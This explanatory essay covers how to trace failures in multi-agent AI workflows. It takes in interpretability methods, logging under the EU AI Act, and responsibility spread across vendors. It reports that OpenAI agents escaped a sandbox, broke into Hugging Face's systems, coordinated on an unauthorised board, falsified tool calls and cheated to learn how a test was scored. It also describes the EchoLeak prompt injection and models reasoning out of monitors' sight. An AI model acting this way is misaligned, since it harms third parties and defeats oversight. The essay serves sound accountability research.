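Newer models can solve harder problems without writing any reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, links this ability to two causes: lower perplexity (better prediction of ordinary text) after initial training, and certain changes in model design. They call the ability an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

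Researchers measure a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps by how long a person would need for tasks that the model solves this way half the time. *Think Fast* (2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and its median forecast was that this time could pass seven minutes by 2028. A follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, estimates that GPT-6 Astra is probably at 15 to 40 minutes already, with a full range of eight minutes to an hour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar jump in mathematics. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the models AISI had tested before.

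A person can find the total on an invoice in a few seconds, and a current model can do it without writing out any reasoning. The absence of the euro sign from the model's written reasoning is therefore very weak evidence that it overlooked the sign. Written reasoning is likely to be more informative about a long planning step, although models are quickly becoming able to do harder tasks without it.

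### Removing parts of the input

In context attribution, the analyst removes or masks parts of the input and measures how much the probability of the original output changes. This avoids relying on the model's own account of why it produced the output. The simplest version removes one part at a time, so testing every sentence of a 1,000-sentence input takes 1,001 model calls, including one with nothing removed.

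ContextCite, a method from 2024 on which much later work builds, removes many parts at once. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Divide the input into k parts, such as sentences.
2. Make M altered inputs, keeping each part with a probability of one half.
3. For each altered input, compute the log-probability that the model would give the original output.
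4. Fit a formula that predicts this log-probability from the parts that were kept.

The formula gives each part a weight wᵢ, and the fit minimises

(1/M) Σⱼ (yⱼ − b − Σᵢ wᵢmᵢⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

where yⱼ is the log-probability for altered input j, mᵢⱼ is 1 if that input kept part i and 0 if not, and b is a constant. The last term penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero, on the assumption that only a few parts matter. A part's weight is its attribution score.

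Removing parts at random also handles repetition better. Suppose the invoice gives the amount twice, and the reader returns "12,000" if either copy is present. Removing one copy changes nothing, so removing one part at a time gives both copies a score of zero. The but-for test has the same problem with two readers. With random removal, an altered input scores 1 if the reader still returns the amount and 0 if it doesn't. The average score is 1 when the first copy is present and 0.5 when it is removed, because the second copy remains half the time. Each copy therefore gets a weight of about 0.5.

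For the euro sign, the result depends on what the sign does to the probabilities. Suppose the reader returns the bare "12,000" with a probability of 0.60 when the sign is there and 0.90 when it isn't. The sign's effect is

ln 0.60 − ln 0.90 ≈ −0.41

so it made the bare number less likely. The reader must have registered the sign, and the currency was lost partly by chance when the sampler drew the less complete answer. If the probability is 0.60 in both cases, the effect is zero and the question stays open. The reader may have overlooked the sign, or it may have registered the sign and always leave currencies out. Context attribution measures influence on the output, so it can't detect information that a model processed and then discarded.

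The score also mixes the input's influence with what the model learned in training. If a model would have given the same answer without the input, no part of the input gets a high score, even one that states the answer. This matters for the converter, which may have defaulted to dollars because most amounts in its training data were in dollars. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes to predict from a model's activations whether an answer came from the input or from memory. Errors rose by up to about 70% when the model relied on a misleading passage for a question that called for memory, and by about 30% when it relied on memory although the passage held the answer. The probes did worse when the right answer appeared word for word in an unrelated passage, so their predictions partly depended on matching words.

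In a workflow, a model's output often depends most on another model's output, which has its own sources. *Tokengeist* (2026) therefore applies attribution repeatedly. It traces an answer to earlier passages in an agent's conversation, then traces those passages further back. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and removal-based scores, this raised the share of true sources found from 41.6% to 85.7%. Starting from the wrong payment order, the first round would probably lead to the converter's "$12,000", and later rounds to the reader's output and the invoice. However, conversations in one set had a median of 77 sentences, and the researchers fitted the scores with only 64 altered inputs, too few to determine 77 weights without assuming that most are zero.

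The number of model calls is the main practical limit. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few calls are enough to approximate the effect of removing each part on its own. A model may also treat an invoice with half its lines missing differently from a complete one, because such an invoice is unusual, and making more calls does not solve this problem.

### Attribution graphs

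An engineer has to look inside the reader model to find out whether it detected the euro sign and then discarded it. An attribution graph maps one computation, from the words of the input through intermediate concepts to the next word of the output. Researchers make and test these graphs in a process called circuit tracing.

Single neurons in a language model often respond to many unrelated things, so researchers first train a transcoder. This is a second network that imitates one of the model's processing blocks using features, of which only a few are active at a time. People can often recognise what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains the next step. The researchers run the model on the prompt, replace the blocks with their transcoders, and freeze the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts at the values they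 had on that prompt. Each effect is then a simple product,

A = a × w

where a is how active the source feature is and w is the strength of its connection to the target. The effects on a target can be added up.

Suppose the reader's graph contains a feature for euros with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.4 to the output "€". This feature raises the score of "€" by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Another feature, which responds to requests for plain numbers, has an activation of 3 and a connection of −0.5 to "€", so it lowers the score by 1.5. Together they lower the score by 0.7, and the answer starts with "12" instead. This graph would support the explanation that the reader detected the currency but left it out of the answer.

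The engineer can test the explanation by switching off the plain-number feature in the original model and running it again. If the reader now writes "€12,000", the feature probably suppressed the euro sign. If nothing changes, the graph was misleading. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) cites work by Hanna and Ameisen that applies a similar standard to models writing rhymes. To show that a model plans a rhyming word, they require a feature that predicts the word before the model writes it and also affects whether the model writes it.

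A missing euro feature would be harder to interpret. The reader may have overlooked the sign, but the transcoder may also have failed to learn such a feature, or the researchers may have removed it when they simplified the graph. For example, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps only enough features to account for 80% of the effect on the output, and enough connections to account for 95% of the effect between features. These percentages describe how much of the graph survives the simplification, not how much of the original model's behavior the graph explains.

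Freezing the attention patterns is a problem in the invoice case because the engineer wants to know whether the model reading the invoice attended to the euro sign at all. A graph can show the effects of the attention pattern, but not why the model attended to one word and not another.

Graphs also take a lot of expert work, and many remain hard to understand. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them to study one of Anthropic's models in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves. Most of their prompts were short, whereas an agent's prompt may contain a whole web page and a long history of earlier actions.

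### A web agent that invented buttons

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried several interpretability methods on a web agent. The agent, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, carried out tasks on live websites and had to choose each action from a list of those available on the page. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, it chose something not on the list. For instance, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist.

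A linear probe could often predict these errors before the model began writing its answer. Given one invented action and one valid one, it scored the invented one higher 80% of the time. The researchers then used a similar probe to push the model's activations away from invention as it began to name a page element. This corrected 85% of the invented actions but turned 7% of the valid ones into inventions. In every 1,000 actions, the intervention would reduce the number of inventions from 326 to about 96. An action counted as valid if it was on the list, so a corrected action was not necessarily useful.

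The result shows that the model had often chosen a faulty action before it began to write, and that the engineer could change the outcome by changing the model's internal state. It doesn't show why the model chose that action. The probe's direction also depended on the prompt's format. When the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, the probe predicted less well and the push had much less effect.

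Attempts to find the responsible parts of the model were less successful. The best combination of changes to attention heads and processing blocks corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions. Amplifying single blocks produced strings of nonsense, whereas the model's natural mistakes were plausible names for buttons that didn't exist. Most of the standard features from a sparse autoencoder, a relative of the transcoder, had no recognisable connection with the error.

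Aghzal and colleagues also tried to find which part of the prompt mattered. Adding noise to the model's representation of the action list cut the average probability of the word "Search" to about 0.33, compared with 0.67 when they added the noise to the task description. The list clearly mattered, but they couldn't determine which of its properties led to the error. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before, so it could recover the name from its history when the list was corrupted. The history was again a backup that hid the influence of the source the agent had actually used, the list.

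A clean comparison needs two prompts that differ in a single detail. The researchers removed the valid action the agent had chosen, but this produced an invented action only 38% of the time, and the two runs then visited different pages. The reader's step is easier to compare because an engineer can delete one euro sign and keep everything else the same.

### Failures that involve several agents

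The web agent worked alone. As of December 2026, researchers seem not to have published any case that combines written reasoning, context attribution and internal tracing to explain a real failure across several agents, or that follows such a failure from one model's circuits into another's. Zheng and colleagues trained their probes to read judge models rather than the agents that failed. *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (2025) is a research agenda that proposes documenting, for each failure, the internal components involved, the route information took between agents, and tests of the explanation.

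The nearest practical example concerns detection. OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox during an evaluation in 2026 and later broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through a new monitoring system that includes activation probes. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. Reviewer models also read the agents' reasoning and tool use, so it's unclear from this result how much the probes contributed. Investigators can use such an alert to decide where to start looking, but it doesn't explain why the agents acted as they did.

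In principle, an engineer could investigate a workflow one model at a time. The log contains the text passed between agents, so an explanation of the converter's error can start from the exact words the converter received. The engineer then needs to trace a model's internals only at the steps that other evidence already makes suspicious.

### Storing a model's internal state or recomputing it

Internal tracing needs the activations from the failed run. A model computes them as it works and normally discards them. Saving them all is expensive. For a model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, at two bytes per number, one vector per layer takes

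80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

or about 1.3 MB for each token. A run of 100,000 tokens would take about 131 GB. A looped transformer, which sends each token through the same layers several times, would need a vector for every pass. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra has this design.

The alternative is to keep the exact tokens, the settings and the model's weights, and recompute the activations when someone needs them. A standard model of this shape has roughly 12 × 80 × 8,192² ≈ 64 billion weights, which take up about 129 GB.

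| What the company keeps | Approximate size | How often |
|---|---|---|
| One vector per layer for 100,000 tokens | 131 GB | For every run |
| The 100,000 tokens, as four-byte numbers | 0.4 MB | For every run |
| The model's weights | 129 GB | Once per model version |

A single long run's activations take as much space as the whole model. Most of the useful tests also require the weights. With saved activations alone, an engineer can apply a probe already trained on that model, but can't switch off a feature and see what the model would have written.

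To recompute, the engineer feeds the model the output it originally produced, so the random numbers from the original sampling aren't needed. The engineer does need the original tokens, including any hidden reasoning, and not just the text, because the same text can split into tokens in more than one way. The company also has to keep any later adjustments to the weights and use the same numerical precision. Small rounding differences will remain unless the company uses batch-invariant routines.

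Saving activations still makes sense for a few short, important steps. If the reader's prompt and answer total 200 tokens, its activations take about 262 MB. A company that already runs a probe during normal operation can save only the probe's scores. The long run's scores take 0.2 MB at two bytes per token, but they measure only what the probe was trained to detect.

### What users of closed models can see

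Users of a closed model cannot store or recompute its activations, because they only send and receive text while the weights and activations stay with the provider. Logging every request in full doesn't help, since recomputing the activations from a logged input requires the weights.

People tracing a failure may not have the complete text of the model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviewed providers' documentation in May 2026, found that OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning and a count of the hidden tokens, but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic returned the full reasoning, a summary or nothing, depending on the setting, and its Fable and Mythos models returned nothing by default. Another model chooses what to leave out of a summary, so the original reasoning may have mentioned the euro sign even if the summary doesn't.

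Official evaluators can face restrictions too. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process OpenAI models' full reasoning only with the company's own models. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Models from the same family may also share blind spots, so an OpenAI model might overlook the same omission as the model it was checking.

An engineer can still do context attribution from outside the model if the provider doesn't reveal probabilities. The engineer can send the invoice to the model that reads it 100 times with the euro sign and 100 times without it, then count the answers that omit the currency. That is enough to distinguish a rate of 60% from one of 90%, though testing 50 parts of a long prompt this way would take about 5,000 calls. The engineer could also give the same invoice to an open model and trace its activations. If that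 model omitted the currency too, the engineer might form a hypothesis about the closed model from the open model's circuits, but only the provider could check it inside the model that failed.

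## From cause to responsibility when several organisations are involved

Proving that the reader's dropped euro sign caused the $1,200 underpayment doesn't establish who is responsible or liable for it. Responsibility depends on who had a duty to prevent the outcome, and liability depends on whom the law requires to pay compensation or a penalty.

Causation, responsibility and liability can each exist without the others. If someone instructed the reader to return a plain number, the reader's output caused the error, but that person is responsible. A company whose checker approves everything neglects its duty even in a week when every invoice is right. The buyer owes the supplier the missing $1,200 whichever model made the mistake. The supplier can therefore claim it without a failure attribution, but the buyer needs one if it wants a software vendor to cover the late-payment fee.

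### Three companies with three logs

Suppose the buyer rents the reader, the converter and the checker from three companies, whose systems pass their results directly to one another. Each company keeps a complete log of its own step and sees nothing else.

| Company | What its log contains | What it cannot tell from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Reader company | The invoice for €12,000 and the output "12,000" | Whether the missing currency affected the payment |
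| Converter company | The input "12,000" and the output "$12,000" | Whether the invoice named a currency |
| Checker company | The invoice, the proposed $12,000 and the approval | Which earlier step lost the currency |

The checker company is in the best position, because it can compare the invoice with the payment as soon as the supplier complains. But no company can answer these questions alone:

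- Did the converter receive exactly what the reader sent? An investigator needs both companies' logs to find out.
- Do the three records belong to the same payment? If the companies number their jobs differently and handled several invoices for 12,000 that day, the times may not settle it.
- Would the right payment have followed if the reader had included the currency? Only the other two companies can re-run their models.
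- Who had agreed to deal with a missing currency? The answer is spread over three contracts, and each vendor has seen only its own.

The reader company's log and the converter company's log may also disagree about whether the reader sent the word "euros". One record may be false, or the connection between the two systems may have lost the word. Each company has an interest in trusting its own record. If the buyer had routed the messages through its own computers and kept copies, it could at least tell on which side the word disappeared.

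### The problem of many hands

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum describes the "problem of many hands", a phrase the political theorist Dennis Thompson had used about government. People usually blame someone who contributed to a harm and was at fault, for example through carelessness. When many people build a system, it can be hard to find anyone who clearly meets both conditions. One of Nissenbaum's cases is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses to at least six patients in the 1980s. Software errors, missing hardware safeguards and poor testing all contributed, and they were the work of different people.

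Each of the three vendors could argue that it did its job. The reader company returned the amount, as the buyer had asked. The converter company converted the number it received. The checker company could say that it had agreed to compare figures, and the figures matched. Each defence is partly true, but if the buyer accepts all three, nobody is held responsible for the error.

Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh extend the problem to chains of companies in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). They describe an "accountability horizon", the point in the chain beyond which a company can't see. A company may know its direct suppliers and customers but not its suppliers' suppliers. Companies increasingly rent AI as a service, which leaves the provider in control of the technology. A chain may also cross countries with different laws.

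These are good reasons to expect that responsibility will be hard to establish, but they don't show that it disappears. Adding contributors doesn't automatically reduce anyone's share, since each of the three models in the original invoice workflow had the highest possible degree of responsibility. Nissenbaum treats many hands as an obstacle to accountability that better rules can overcome. She recommends clear standards of care and, for some software, strict liability (liability without proof of fault).

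### Duties assigned in advance

The buyer can avoid much of the dispute by assigning duties before anything goes wrong. Its contracts could require the reader company to state a currency with every amount, the converter company to send back any amount without one, and the checker company to compare currencies as well as figures. The buyer could then see the converter company's breach in that company's own log, which contains the input "12,000" and the output "$12,000". It wouldn't have to show what the reader did, or which of the three errors was decisive.

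The contracts could also settle who pays. If the checker company agreed to cover late fees for any payment it wrongly approved, the buyer would have one company to claim from. The checker company could then try to recover the money from the other two, so it would have a strong reason to demand their logs in advance.

This works best for foreseeable errors. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that draws on 23 experts, points out that an incident can arise from the interaction of components that each perform as expected. Suppose one contract requires the reader company to return plain numbers and another requires the converter company to assume dollars. Both companies can fulfil their contracts and the supplier will still receive too little. Somebody therefore needs a duty to check that the parts work together,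 and here the natural candidate is the buyer, who combined them.

A small buyer may also be unable to negotiate such terms with a large AI company that offers everyone the same contract. Legislation can assign duties that the buyer could not negotiate.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, assigns duties by role. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The Act's logging duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk.

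The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of daily operation. Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

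As of December 2026, none of these three articles applies yet. The general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

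| High-risk systems | When the logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

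New copies of an older system also count as older if the design is unchanged, so a provider could keep selling a system without these logs for years. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the duty to report serious incidents has applied since 2 August 2026. But the EU also postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how much the earlier date matters in practice.

### Whether compliant logs would identify the step

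Annex III does not list paying suppliers, so the Act would probably require no logs from the invoice workflow. If the same three companies instead assessed loan applications for a bank, the Act would place duties on the provider of the whole system and on the bank as deployer. The reader company might be only a component supplier, with no duty to keep logs under Article 19, even if its reader dropped the currency from an applicant's salary.

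Article 25 partly fills this gap by requiring the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The 2026 regulation adds fines for breaches. The agreement would help an investigator only if it covered the reader's exact inputs and outputs, and the parties may well disagree about whether compliance requires that.

Article 12 names specific log fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Their logs must record the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Other systems need only a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". Future standards may decide what that requires. For now, a regulator could argue that a log must show where a salary lost its currency, and a provider could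 reply that times, results and error messages are enough.

Pustozerova and colleagues observe that the Act prescribes no fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory, or delegation from one agent to another. They also warn that six months may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues more broadly in its abstract that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough when people and AI share the work, because many failures come from confusion about who was supposed to do or check something.

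A compliant log may therefore be enough to show what one company's system did, but it is much less likely to settle a dispute among three companies, because none of the three articles requires them to use a common identifier or keep one another's messages.

Regulators will have some power to collect evidence after an incident. The 2026 regulation allows the EU's AI Office to order a company to retain data and give access to its systems. These powers mainly apply when the system and its underlying model come from the same corporate group, so national authorities will mostly handle incidents that involve chains of unrelated companies.

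### Sharing evidence between organisations

To combine several companies' logs, an investigator first has to know which records belong together. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers for agents, which a tool provider could require before allowing an agent to use its service. It also notes that investigators may have to combine the logs of different agents if one continues another's work. In the invoice case, each message could carry the payment number and the sending agent's identifier. The companies could then find the relevant records without sharing their entire logs.

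An agent's name alone doesn't show whose authority it acted under. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording who started a task, who delegated it, and whether the agent used a person's permissions or its own. They also recommend recording how much freedom the agent had in both its design and the actual run, because an agent designed to need a person's approval for every action may have been running with permission to act alone.

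Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, separate what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep in case investigators ask:

| Type of evidence | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or harmless parts | Complete inputs and outputs of the models and other components, with times and identifiers |
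| System information | Exact version, public documentation, harmless settings | Design and training documents, and a record of changes |
| Tool information | Name, version, possible actions, access requirements | The agent's calls, the results, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. They could not tell from the public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the exact email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators supervised access to the same version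 of the model to reconstruct what happened.

Such evidence may no longer exist when someone asks for it. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and that Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store neither by default. A customer with such an agreement would have to keep its own copy, since there would be no other.

Companies also have reasons to withhold evidence. An honest report can expose trade secrets or help an opponent in court, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could cause an incident just to force a disclosure. They point to European aviation, where the law requires reports, has identifying details removed from them, and takes a non-punitive approach to those who report. This works well for learning about common failures but is less useful to a buyer who has to know which vendor made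 the error, so investigators may need confidential access to details that a public report leaves out.

The proposals are plausible, but they are based on expert judgement and case analysis. Neither Ezell and colleagues nor Pustozerova and colleagues measured whether investigators find the right cause more often when they have the recommended records.

### An inquiry into about 1,200 agents

The largest published reconstruction of this kind concerns the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR, which evaluates AI models. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

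The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the unauthorised message board that the agents had used, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited written reasoning. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators matched messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, which let them trace influence from one agent to another. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. One agent, a coordinator, sent roughly a tenth of the work assignments on the board during its active periods. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs, the run's agent had received an assignment that originated with this coordinator, directly or through other agents. Because the sample was small, the true share of such runs could be anywhere from about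 15% to 50%.

These links show who influenced whom, but not what would have happened without the coordinator. Testing that would have required running the agents again, but OpenAI had withdrawn the main model from use, even by its own researchers. The investigators concluded from the agents' written reasoning that the main motive for the attack was to learn how the cybersecurity test was scored. That conclusion depends on how accurately the written reasoning reflected why the agents acted.

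The choice of records made a large difference. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample tends to make participation look more common than it was. OpenAI later added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, by searching for agents that had used the board. The investigators substantially revised their report after each return visit. To check how complete the final set was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They estimated that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but that these transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of the activity because many had gaps.

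At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but their automated search had missed at least one, and more careful falsification would be harder to spot. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board, but could not rule it out. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events. They never learned why a large group of agents stopped at once on 12 July.

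The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens each, far too long to read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. This judge model overlooked a large amount of data for one draft figure and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and described one plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on this model. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis, but were not confident they would have detected any.

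The inquiry did not assess whether OpenAI had met its duties. Its agreed scope excluded the quality of the company's safeguards, the origin of the behaviour in training, and the plans to prevent a repetition. The inquiry did find that the test's developers had contributed by unintentionally including many impossible tasks, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible. This is a case of many hands, so a complete account of responsibility would have to consider what both organisations should have checked.

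Records from a second organisation can corroborate the findings of such an inquiry. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the OpenAI transcripts support that date. But the investigators could not compel anyone to provide evidence. OpenAI decided which dates the inquiry covered, chose what to provide and could remove confidential information from the report, although the investigators say they noted every removal that mattered to their conclusions.

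The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. As long as companies decide whether to let investigators in, investigators have to consider whether a harsh report will lead a company to refuse the next inquiry. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.
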